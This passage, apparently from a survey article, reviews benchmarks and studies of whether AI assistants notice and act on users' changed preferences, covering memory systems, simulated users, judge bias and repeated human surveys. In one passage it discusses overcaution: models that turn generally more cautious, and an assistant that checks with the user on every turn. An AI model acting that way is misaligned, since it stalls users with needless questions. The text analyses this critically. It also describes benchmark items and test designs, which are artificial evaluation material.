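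The generator then writes a short conversation in which the user mentions the event but not the new preferences. Later conversations follow the updated state, and some express the new preferences. At least 30 days after the user last expressed a preference, the generator can create a situation in which a good reply depends on it. The model under test reads the whole history, which averages about 163,000 tokens (word fragments), and picks one of five replies. One reply fits the current preference. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the original preference.

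For example, one simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she responds warmly to replies told as little stories. By late November, after events including a restaurant fire and a heritage award, her hidden state has changed to favor step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a "confidence jolt". All five candidate replies suit the situation, and only her hidden state determines which is correct. The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day, while the outdated one describes her walking to City Hall at dawn.

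Finally, a filter removes any question that at least one of five language models answers correctly without the history. About 9 percent of the 45,006 candidate questions passed.

### Measures and results

Li and colleagues report two measures besides accuracy:

outdated share = wrong answers that pick the outdated reply / all wrong answers

accuracy gap = accuracy on changed preferences − accuracy on unchanged preferences

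The outdated share is calculated only for questions that include an outdated reply. One of the four wrong replies is outdated, so the share would be 25 percent if errors were spread evenly. A model that got 60 of these questions wrong would then pick the outdated reply about 15 times. If it picked that reply 30 times, its outdated share would be 50 percent.

Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of the questions correctly, and the average was 26.3 percent. The outdated share averaged 29.2 percent and was above 25 percent for every model. Every model was also less accurate on changed preferences, by 2.7 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues conclude that recalling what a user said and identifying what the user wants now are separate capabilities, and that current models lack the second.

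### Adding one sentence that states the change

Better evidence for this conclusion comes from a smaller experiment with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues used the generator's records to pick out the conversations that expressed the old value, mentioned the life event or expressed the new value. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user says that her preference changed after the event and names the new value.

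| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and the added sentence | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300 but did not help either model, so the length of the history was not the main problem. The added sentence raised the two models' accuracy by 22 and 11 points. The comparison is close to matched because only that sentence differs.

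A control experiment on 195 of these questions makes Gemini 4 Argon's result less clear. Li and colleagues replaced the original sentence with an irrelevant one about clearing out an email inbox. The irrelevant sentence hardly changed GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, so that model's gain came from the original sentence's content. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy rose from 57.9 to 62.6 percent with the irrelevant sentence and to 68.2 percent with the original. Nearly half of its gain may therefore have nothing to do with learning about the change.

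GPT-6 Astra also got 51 percent of the questions wrong even when it was given the new preference, so those errors can't come from failing to infer the change. Some may come from the replies. When the two models named the value expressed in a single reply, they agreed with the generator's records only about 82 percent of the time.

### Retrieval and memory tools

An assistant with a long history often searches it for relevant passages instead of reading all of it. Li and colleagues tested this by giving five models only ten turns of conversation, selected by shared keywords, similarity of meaning or date. Every method lowered accuracy for every model. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 percent to between 40.3 and 42.8 percent.

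The searches failed because they retrieved text resembling the question, and someone describing a medical diagnosis does not usually mention how she likes her replies structured. Keyword search found the conversation with the life event for 18.5 percent of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1 percent.

Writing notes in advance did not help either. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon took notes on the relevant conversations, with an instruction to record any changed preference, and then answered from the notes. They scored 21.5 and 42.0 percent, lower than when they read the same conversations directly. Li and colleagues also tested Mem0, a widely used memory system that extracts and stores facts as conversations arrive. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9 percent with Mem0 and 19.3 percent with the full history. This is weak evidence about Mem0, because GPT-4.1 was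 one of the five filter models and did no better than guessing even when it read the full history.

### How much of the error comes from the change

Ten of the 25 models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing, mostly because the filter removes questions where the right reply looks best on its face. In the remaining questions, some other reply tends to look better, so a model that makes little use of the history does worse than one that picks at random. GPT-5 scored 15.4 percent even when the preference had not changed. When the filter required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7 percent. The 52.8 percent figure is therefore useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often an assistant would satisfy a real user.

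The accuracy gap seems real, but it is also small next to the total error. On average, models got 72.1 percent of questions wrong when the preference was unchanged and 74.9 percent wrong when it had changed. HorizonBench therefore mostly measures how hard it is for models to work out and apply a preference from a long history, whether or not it has changed. Low-scoring models have little room to show a gap, however, and among the five models that scored above 40 percent the gap averaged 4.2 points. Across all 25 models, the gap grew to 5.7 points in a version with shorter histories, where the user had expressed the preference within the past two weeks, but that version had only 233 questions about changed preferences.

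The 25 percent reference for the outdated share is harder to defend. It assumes that a model that doesn't know the current preference is equally likely to pick any of the four wrong replies. But the outdated reply matches something the user did express, which may make it more plausible than replies built on values that a language model proposed as contrasts. The size of the effect also depends on which model generated the questions. The outdated share was 38.2 percent on questions generated by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7 percent on those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6 percent on those from Gemini 3 Flash. The Claude and Gemini questions make up 77 percent of the benchmark, and on them the average model's outdated share was close to the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly.

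The 200-question experiment also gives reason to doubt that the outdated reply's share of wrong answers measures only a failure to notice changes. When GPT-6 Astra read only the relevant conversations, 52 percent of its wrong answers picked the outdated reply. Adding a sentence that stated the change reduced both models' errors, but the outdated share fell only to 48 percent for GPT-6 Astra and from 56 to 55 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. If the share measured only a failure to notice changes, stating the change should have reduced it much more. A fairer baseline would be how often the same model picks the outdated reply without seeing any of the history.

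The test also assumes that the event implies the new preference. Li and colleagues checked this on 60 questions. Three annotators saw the old value and what the user said about the event, then chose which of five values described the user afterwards. The majority chose the designated value on 52 questions (86.7 percent), compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. The official answer is doubtful for the other 8, and with so small a sample the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 76 to 93 percent. The annotators also had an easier task than the models, because they were shown the relevant event and the preference it might have affected.

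Doubtful answers do not explain the low scores, though. On the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the designated value, the 25 models still averaged only 29.9 percent. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3 percent on these questions and Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2 percent, so at least one current model does much better on the clear cases.

It is also unclear whether an assistant should change its behaviour on this kind of evidence. Most life events in the generator don't change preferences, so an assistant that changed its style after every event would make many false updates. A sensible assistant might ask the restaurant owner whether she wants a plan or a story. Dey and colleagues found that people often like such questions, but HorizonBench doesn't offer one as a possible reply.

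### STALE and its three probes

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. Each of its 400 scenarios pairs a user's statement with a later one that makes it outdated without contradicting it. The scenarios cover the user's preferences and facts about his life, such as where he lives and when he is free.

In half the scenarios, the later statement directly invalidates the earlier one because both concern the same thing. For example, a user says he lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one part of the user's life invalidates a statement about another. For example, a user says he cycles to work and later says he has broken his leg, which rules out cycling although he never mentions his commute. Language models wrote the statements, and members of the research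 team reviewed them. Chao and colleagues then placed each pair in a history of 50 conversations totaling about 150,000 tokens.

They asked three questions about every scenario. For the cyclist, the first asks whether he still commutes by bike, to see whether the system notices the change. The second asks for a bike maintenance plan "since" he rides every day, which tests whether the system rejects an outdated premise. In the third, the user asks for help planning this week's commute without mentioning the bike or the leg, and the system has to act on the new state. These are some of the results, with direct invalidation before the slash and knock-on invalidation after it:

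| System | Notices the change | Rejects the premise | Acts on the new state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
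| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among models without added memory, at 55.2 percent. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may well do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 92 percent of direct changes when asked about them, but rejected the outdated premise in only 30 percent of the same scenarios. It scored lower on knock-on changes than on direct ones in every probe.

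A low score on the premise probe may not always reflect a mistake. The question comes after the broken leg, so a system could take "since the user rides every day" as news that he has recovered. Chao and colleagues reduced this problem by checking that the new state should still hold on the date of the question. Even so, deferring to what someone has just said is often reasonable, so the other two probes give clearer evidence of whether a system updates.

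A language model graded the answers. It agreed with human graders on 95.8 percent of 240 answers and was slightly too strict. On the probe that tests whether a system acts on the new state, it rejected 7 of the 42 answers that the human graders accepted, so the true scores there may be a little higher.

Chao and colleagues looked more closely at LightMem, an existing memory system. It retrieved the new evidence for 67.8 percent of questions about acting on the new state, but even when it had that evidence, 78.6 percent of its answers were wrong. In one case, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. The assistant correctly said he had moved when asked directly, but when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it began with advice about Seattle.

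### A memory system that retires old facts

Chao and colleagues built a prototype memory system called CUPMem to address this problem. When a new conversation arrives, a language model compares it with the stored facts it might affect and decides whether to keep each fact, replace it, mark it as outdated or mark the current state as unknown. The model also checks related areas, so news about a user's health can lead it to retire a fact about their commute. The assistant then bases its answers on the facts that remain active.

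With GPT-4o mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, with most of the gain coming from noticing changes and rejecting premises. It scored only 32 percent on acting on the new state after direct changes and 43 percent after knock-on changes, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any added memory. The probe that tests acting on the new state is the closest to everyday use, since people mostly ask an assistant for help and don't quiz it about what it remembers.

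The overall score also leaves out false updates. Every STALE scenario contains a real change, so a system that doubted every old fact would get full marks for noticing changes. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a test in which half the old information was still valid. Starting again with an empty memory rejected all the outdated information but also lost all the valid information. That test did not include CUPMem, so CUPMem's rate of false updates remains unclear.

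Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMem on a sample of STALE's knock-on scenarios, which they rewrote so that an agent leaves a team and later returns. CUPMem scored 80.6 percent, while their own method scored 58.9 percent. But CUPMem used about 2.0 million tokens per scenario, roughly nine times as many as the methods that used the fewest. Because they changed the task, the 80.6 percent is not comparable with the original 68.0 percent.

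CUPMem did much worse on medical records. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight memory systems on four clinical benchmarks with two models, and CUPMem came last in seven of the eight comparisons. Haghifam and colleagues were testing a competing system of their own, but the result is plausible because CUPMem sorts facts into categories designed for everyday life, and clinical questions often ask about past treatment as well as the patient's current state. *EvalMem* (2026) found that no memory system led on all the datasets it used, which is another reason not to generalise from one benchmark.

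### Outdated facts alongside current ones

LightMem's errors suggest that an old fact can mislead a system even when it has found the new one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested this with 74 questions about facts that a later statement had replaced. In one condition, the model saw the current fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, it saw the current fact, the outdated one and two unrelated statements. They told the model that later statements override earlier ones.

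Both models answered every question correctly in the first condition. In the second, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 new errors gave the outdated answer. Both conditions used the same amount of text, so the outdated fact itself caused the errors. It may not have done so only because it was outdated, since the current "facts" were invented and the outdated ones often matched common knowledge. For instance, the models had to say that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* after an earlier statement had named Beaumarchais. A model's training data has no such correct answer for a user's taste in replies, so the effect on preferences could be smaller.

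The position of old information can also affect answers, though this varies by model. In *When Context Changes* (2026), users stated their new preferences outright. Moving a mention of the old preference closer to the question raised a Qwen model's rate of outdated answers from 14.8 to 36.7 percent, while GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either case.

A memory system can therefore put the right fact first and still produce wrong answers. *StaleBench* (2026) tested releases of Mem0 and found that one adjustment put the current fact at the top of the results 97.3 percent of the time. Only 57.3 percent of the answers were right, because the adjustment had filled the rest of the results with older versions of the same fact. Merging the versions into one raised accuracy to 90.0 percent, but the current fact came first just as often as before, so an evaluator who checked only the top result would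 have missed the improvement. *StaleBench* also warns against scoring a system by tracing its memories back to the original messages if the system rewrites what it stores. In its tests, this method made a 9-point difference look like 73 points.

### What these tests leave out

The simulated users in HorizonBench and STALE never react to the answer under test. If a real assistant told the restaurant owner a story, she could reply "just give me the steps", and the assistant might get the next answer right. Missing the change would then result in one unhelpful reply. But a user who didn't notice that her assistant was relying on an outdated fact might follow bad advice for weeks. Because each question ends with the first answer, neither test can distinguish these cases or measure adaptation lag or persistence.

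The simulated users' changes are also tidier than real ones. STALE gives each user a single change, while HorizonBench allows several but dates each one exactly. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) instead takes its changes from records of what real people clicked on and read. Its data include sudden bursts of interest that could reflect a passing need or the start of a lasting one. These changes are more realistic, but nobody knows for certain what those people wanted, a problem that simulated users avoid.

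Most of the runs also tested a model reading a transcript, but a deployed assistant might have its own memory, a search tool and standing instructions from its provider, and any of these could change the result. The memory systems in these studies are components that a developer could add to a product, and the researchers often paired them with old or small models. A low score for GPT-4o mini with one of these systems is weak evidence of how an assistant with a newer model and a different memory would perform.

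An evaluator could adapt the method to a real product by setting up pairs of matched accounts, mentioning the life event in only one account of each pair, and then asking the same question from both accounts in a new session.

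## Tests with simulated users who give feedback

Unlike the users in HorizonBench and STALE, some simulated users react to the assistant's answers by complaining, correcting it or saying that they now want something else. An evaluator can then check whether the system's next answer differs and, if the conversation is long enough, count how many turns the change took.

### Learning a fixed preference over many sessions

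In the simplest design, the simulated user's preferences never change, and the test measures how much she has to correct the assistant. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind, in which an assistant and a simulated user solve problems together over several sessions. Assistants that remembered the user's preferences completed more tasks and needed less effort from her. The paper also reports a study in which human users had a better experience when the assistant had memory.

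*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) used this benchmark for a much longer test, with 60 user profiles and 60 sessions for each. Each profile averaged 43 preferences, written as rules for particular situations, such as how to set out algebra. Llama 3.3 70B simulated the users, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the assistant. They worked on maths and programming problems, with at most ten turns per session.

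The researchers compared six kinds of memory. Their own, VARS, stores preferences from the conversation and uses the user's next message to learn which ones to bring up. Words like "redo" count against the memories it has just used, and words like "thanks" count in their favour. Five of the six are shown here:

| Memory | Tasks completed | Sessions that ran out of turns | User's tokens per session |
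|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| All stored preferences every time | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |
| Search for relevant preferences | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| Summary of each past session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |

Memory hardly affected how many tasks the assistant completed, and supplying every stored preference was worse than having no memory. VARS completed slightly more tasks than session summaries, but the difference could be due to chance. The user typed somewhat less with VARS, and fewer sessions ran out of turns, though the reduction in those sessions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046, one-sided test).

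Completion didn't improve with experience either. VARS completed 54.1 percent of tasks in the last 30 sessions, which implies about 56.3 percent in the first 30. The later problems may have been harder, so the drop doesn't show that memory did any harm.

Even a clear improvement across sessions would not show that a system can reverse course. If a user's preferences never change, a system can do well by keeping everything it learns and relying on it more each time, which could make a reversal harder. VARS keeps a long-term record of each user that never resets and that grew throughout the 60 sessions. Suppose a user asks for every step of the algebra for 30 sessions and then wants only the answer. VARS would then store two contradictory rules and a long record favouring the old one. It might still adapt, because it also keeps a short-term record that resets each session, but Hao and colleagues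 did not test this. Their study is like the six-period example stopped after period 3, when Systems A and B have behaved identically.

### A student who changes her mind during a lesson

In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) did test a reversal in a student's preference. They built an automated tutor for two kinds of student, those who like explanations and those who would rather answer questions and work things out. Each teaching style has its own add-on to the same language model. After each student reply, a small program called a router picks the add-on for the tutor's next turn. The router learned from conversations in which the student's preference stayed the same.

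In the switch test, a language model played a student whose preference flipped once during an eight-turn lesson, at a random turn from the second to the seventh. The tutor could first see the change in the student's reply to that turn, so it could adapt no earlier than the next turn. One student wrote, "You're just telling me facts again; ask me a real question instead." The test had 1,000 lessons, half for each direction of change. A different model compared pairs of complete lessons and judged which tutor suited the student better, with ties counting as half a win.

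When students switched from wanting explanations to wanting questions, the adaptive tutor won 55 percent of the time against a tutor that kept to the style they wanted before the switch. When students switched the other way, it won 56 percent. Since 50 percent would be a draw, this advantage is small, but probably real. Against a tutor that always used the style students wanted after the switch, it won 81 and 67 percent of the time, respectively. Against a tutor that knew about the change in advance, it won only 47 and 40 percent.

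The router picked the new style at the first opportunity in 39.8 percent of lessons. Shen and colleagues report a mean extra delay of 0.65 turns, but this understates the delay because it excludes the 338 of 1,000 lessons in which the router never picked the new style after the change. Some of those lessons ended too soon, since a student who changed her mind at turn seven left the tutor only one more turn. A better measure of adaptation lag would be the share of lessons in which the router switched within one, two or three turns of the change, among lessons that lasted that long after it.

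Shen and colleagues also tracked satisfaction, the share of student replies that contained no objection. For the adaptive tutor it fell from 84.9 percent before the change to 62.5 percent at the change, then recovered to 74.3 percent one turn later. They present this rebound as a sign that the tutor adapted, but tutors that could not switch add-ons rebounded almost as much:

| Tutor | At the change | One turn later | Rise (points) |
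|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 62.5% | 74.3% | 11.8 |
| Always explains | 62.7% | 73.7% | 11.0 |
| Always asks questions | 57.8% | 67.9% | 10.1 |
| Model without add-ons | 64.1% | 73.7% | 9.6 |

Switching therefore accounts for only about 1 to 2 points of the rebound under the difference-in-differences calculation from the opening section. The other tutors could also read the student's complaint, so they may have adjusted a little within their usual style. Two turns after the change, the adaptive tutor did better than the others, at 71.8 percent against 64.0 to 69.0 percent. From the third turn on, it was level with two of them.

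The ability to switch also made results worse for some students who never changed their minds. Among students who wanted explanations throughout, the adaptive tutor won only 44.4 percent of comparisons with the tutor that always explained. This is probably because the router sometimes picked the wrong style, which would be a false update.

### Training on users' follow-up messages

A user's next message can also serve as training data, and users write these messages without the provider having to ask for ratings. Shen and colleagues trained their add-ons this way. After each practice turn, a frozen copy of the model received the student's reaction and a description of the intended teaching style. It then calculated how likely each word of the tutor's turn would have been given this information, and training moved the add-on towards those probabilities. The training skipped turns that had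 satisfied the student.

Shen and colleagues trained each add-on only with students who always wanted its style, then froze the add-ons and the router before the switch test. The test therefore shows whether the router can choose between two already trained behaviours, not whether training can adapt to a changing preference. A student who came to want a third style would still get one of the same two.

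*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Buening et al., 2026) also trains a model on users' later messages. Learning from such messages does not by itself show that a model would follow a user who reversed a preference, because messages from before the reversal would still train it toward the user's earlier preference. Son and colleagues gave less weight to older data of this kind. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same history, then train one on messages from a user who reversed and the other on messages from a user who did not.

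### Free answers and multiple choice

ICF-Bench (Qian and colleagues, 2026) has a part called Dynamic Preference, where each item includes an old preference and a current one, and the model should follow the current one. Another part tests whether a model can forget an instruction. *When Context Changes* reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, got 69.3 percent of 783 Dynamic Preference items right when it wrote its own answers and 70.9 percent right in multiple choice.

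The model was almost equally accurate whether it wrote its own answers or chose from a list, but the old preference accounted for 82.1 percent of its wrong written answers and only 29.4 percent of its wrong multiple-choice answers. A list of options probably leads the model to make errors that it would not make on its own. Multiple-choice tests such as HorizonBench could therefore understate how often an assistant falls back on an old preference in ordinary use. GPT-4o labelled most of the written answers, but even if 20 of its labels were wrong, the old preference would still account for at least 73.8 percent of the written errors.

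### When asking is the right response

The October 2026 benchmark by Dey and colleagues gives a system credit for asking the user what she wants when her feedback is ambiguous. It contains 2,939 conversations with 250 simulated users in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Indonesian, and at every turn it labels each preference as established, uncertain or revised.

For example, one simulated user books three-star hotels, and this preference is labelled established. While planning a reunion, she says, "we might push the boat out a bit. Not decided." The label changes to uncertain. The benchmark's hidden plan then changes her preference to four stars. In her next session, she asks for a reunion checklist, and the preference is labelled revised even though she hasn't mentioned four stars. Once she states the new preference, the label returns to established.

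"Revised" therefore covers the time between a change and a clear statement of it. In the human study described earlier, only about a quarter of people wanted the assistant simply to adopt a new preference after a revision, perhaps because the assistant might not have known what it was.

When the evidence was uncertain, 27.0 percent of people chose a reply that asked an open question, 28.4 percent one that checked the old preference and 26.6 percent one that offered options. In the hotel example, asking "still three stars for the reunion?" takes the user a few seconds to answer and gives the assistant information that it cannot get by guessing more carefully. But when a preference was established, only 4.4 percent of people chose a reply that asked or checked. The models acted on the existing preference far more often than people wanted:

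| State of the preference | People who chose a reply acting on it | Models' replies that mainly acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 52% |

The models could write the other kinds of reply. When Dey and colleagues told them which kind to use, they complied on 95 percent of turns. But telling them which preferences were established, uncertain or revised made almost no difference. Examples in the prompt raised the share of acceptable replies by 4.7 percentage points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones, so the models became more cautious in general.

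Training worked better. Rewarding good replies raised the average share of acceptable replies from 48.0 to 55.5 percent across four open models. Dey and colleagues then raised the share to 65.5 percent by adding a reward that compared the kind of reply the model was internally preparing with the mix that people preferred in that situation.

The average across the three states can hide excessive caution. An assistant that checked with the user on every turn would be right on all the uncertain and revised turns and wrong on all the established ones, for an average of 66.7 percent. Of the eight models tested, only GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 73 percent. The next best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 63 percent. Evaluators should look at the three states separately.

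The conversations also do not depend on the model under test, so if the model asks whether the user still wants three stars, it never receives her answer. The benchmark can show that a question was reasonable, but not that the model would use the reply well.

### Setting a preference aside without discarding it

Sometimes a preference still holds but does not fit the situation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests such cases with 1,227 pairs of situations covering 45 preferences. The stored preference and the request are the same within each pair, and only the circumstances differ. For instance, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation he has plenty of credit on his wristband, while in the other he has only enough for coffee from the self-serve urn.

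Each model first chose among four replies and later wrote its own answers to the same pairs. A pair counts as a success only if the model uses the preference where it fits, sets it aside where it does not, and answers the request both times. The four models shown here include the highest and lowest success rates in both formats:

| Model | Chose the preference when it fit | Chose it when it did not fit | Success when choosing | Success when writing | Used the preference in both written answers |
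|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Most of the models could tell the two situations apart when they saw possible replies, but all eight usually relied on the preference in both situations when they wrote their own. The results for written replies exclude pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities without committing to one, but this doesn't explain the pattern. Even if GPT-6 Astra hadn't relied on the preference in both situations in any of its excluded pairs, it would still have done so in about 62 percent of all pairs.

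Lu and colleagues also tried a stricter instruction, which told models that a preference can be true without being applicable. With this instruction, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both written answers 54.0 percent of the time, down from 71.0 percent, and its success rate rose from 17.9 to 26.8 percent. In the multiple-choice version, however, seven of the eight models also chose the preference less often when it did fit.

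Some of the failures are debatable. When the coffee drinker could afford only the urn coffee, Claude Opus 5 advised him to skip it and go to another shop. The grading model counted this as a failure to respect his budget, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well agree with the advice. Two people who checked 200 pairs agreed 99.25 percent of the time on whether the preference applied, but they did this after Lu and colleagues had revised the situations, and they did not grade the models' answers.

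No simulated user reacts in this test, and each model gets the two situations separately. The test therefore cannot show whether a system that sets a preference aside will use it again later. An evaluator could check this by giving the same account the situation with little credit first, then the one with plenty of credit in a later session. If the assistant no longer recommended hand-poured coffee in the later session, it would have mistaken a temporary exception for a lasting change in preference.

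### How closely simulated feedback resembles people's

Simulated users can give much clearer feedback than real ones. Shen and colleagues instructed their simulated students to judge only the tutor's last turn. Students who wanted questions but got an unrequested explanation were told to say they would rather have been asked a question. A real student might go quiet or assume the problem was her own. The router missed the change in about a third of lessons despite this unusually direct feedback, so it could well do worse with real students.

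To choose the instructions for the simulated student, three people checked whether its replies in 50 sample exchanges fit the assigned preference. This is some evidence that the replies fit the preference, but not that a real student with that preference would write them.

Dey and colleagues made their simulated users more evasive. They instructed the users to reveal a change through concrete details, such as having read most of a book before six in the morning, and not to announce it. The users were also told to deflect about 40 percent of the time when the assistant names their feelings. This may be more realistic, but how often real people behave this way would have to be measured. A system's score depends on how the simulated users behave, so results from tests whose users behave differently are not comparable.

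Hao and colleagues warn that simulated users may be unrealistically patient or complain in formulaic ways, which could make the benefits of personalisation look larger or smaller than they are. VARS may be especially sensitive to this because it learns from particular words, so it can learn much less from a real user who says "hmm, okay" than from one who says "redo".

Using several models to give the feedback is a partial check. *IDRBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research a topic and write a report, paired three agents with three feedback models. Average scores for how well the reports matched the user's intent were similar across the feedback models. This makes it less likely that one model's quirks determined the results, but all three feedback models could differ from people in the same way.

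Comparisons with real people are more informative. The human study by Mehri and colleagues supports the claim that memory helps users, but it does not show that an assistant follows a reversal in their preferences. Shen and colleagues asked three people to compare 100 pairs of tutoring lessons, and the majority agreed with the model judge on about 73 percent of the pairs. People also preferred the adaptive tutor to one that received its teaching style as a written instruction, by about the same margin as the judge did (56.0 and 55.3 percent). But these lessons all had fixed preferences. The win rates of 55 and 56 percent in the switch test come entirely from the model judge, and a modest bias in that judge could produce a margin that small.

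### When one model is both user and judge

In the benchmark by Dey and colleagues, the model that played the user also judged whether that user would accept the tested model's reply. This has the advantage that the judge has detailed information about the character. But if the model wrongly predicts what someone with a given preference would want, the same error can affect both the user's messages and the grading. The model may also favour replies that resemble its own writing.

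Dey and colleagues reduced these risks by having a separate panel of three models judge whether each reply was of a suitable kind. The panel judged 57 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's replies and 55 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's to be suitable, but the simulated user accepted 55 percent of Gemini's replies and only 35 percent of Llama's. Some difference is expected, since a reply of a suitable kind can still be poor. But an evaluator who used only one of these measures could reach a different conclusion about the two models depending on which one it was.

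There is some evidence that the simulated users do not strongly favour the model families that generated the benchmark's conversations. Those families were Claude and Gemini, but the users accepted replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 most often, at 80 percent, compared with 65 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

Shen and colleagues also used one model, Qwen3.5-27B, both to play the student and to count the student's objections. This overlap matters less, because the judge only had to recognise a complaint in the reply. Qwen3.5-27B also played the students during training, which is more of a problem. The tutor may have learned which complaints that particular model produces, which would improve its test results without making it better for real students.

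An evaluator can reduce these problems by using models from different developers for training, playing the user and judging. People should also grade a random sample of the conversations, including some in which the user's preference changed.

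## Repeated surveys of real people

People answer the same question differently at different times, even when their preferences haven't changed. To estimate how many false updates a system would make, an evaluator needs to know how often answers change and how many of those changes reflect a real change in preference. Researchers have studied this by asking the same people the same questions several times. These surveys measure the feedback a system would receive, but they don't test how any system responds to it.

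### Kidney choices repeated over several days

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Researchers have proposed using answers like these to guide software that allocates organs, so a person's change of mind could affect patients.

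Participants could complete up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

*Response stability* is how often a person sticks to his usual answer:

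response stability = times he gave his more common answer / times he saw the comparison

Someone who saw a comparison ten times and chose patient A eight times has a response stability of 80 percent and an instability of 20 percent. Average instability ranged from about 6 to 20 percent across comparisons. It was lowest for the two comparisons in which seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and higher for the four with more tradeoffs.

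These percentages can make people look more consistent than they are. The more common answer accounts for at least half of a person's answers, so someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would have an average instability of only 34 percent. A person's answers also differ from each other more often than they differ from the person's usual answer. If someone gives their less common answer 20 percent of the time, any two of their answers will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 percent, of the time. With an instability of 6 percent, two answers will differ 11 percent of the time.

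### Why hard choices are less stable

Keswani and colleagues estimated how hard each repeated comparison was for each person. They used that person's answers to the other comparisons to estimate how much weight they gave each fact, then scored the two patients with those weights and treated the choice as hard if the scores were close. People gave less stable answers if the choice was harder, if they took more facts into account and, to a lesser extent, if they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise, because it is related to how people think about the choice.

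However, people with fixed preferences would also be less stable on hard choices. The model behind the scores assumes that

ln(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = score of A − score of B

A person whose weights never change would still choose B about 5 percent of the time in easy cases, where the gap is 3 in A's favour, and about 27 percent of the time in hard cases, where the gap is 1.

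*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller earlier study, suggests that the noise is greater on questions where people disagree. It asked similar questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two experiments, with 52 people, participants repeated their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, and 86 to 88 percent of the time when opinion was divided.

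Carelessness probably doesn't explain much of this. In all three divisive comparisons, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In one, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. The software also asked people to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time, so few of the differences are likely to be misclicks. Most probably come from close decisions, passing moods and real changes of mind, which these results can't separate.

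### Whether people changed how they decide

Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in a person's whole way of deciding. For each session, they fitted a statistical model to his 60 answers. They then had the models from two sessions predict his choices for the same 10,000 random pairs of patients. *Model stability* is how much the two models agree, after allowing for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

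If two models agree on 80 percent of the pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Stability was lower for sessions further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

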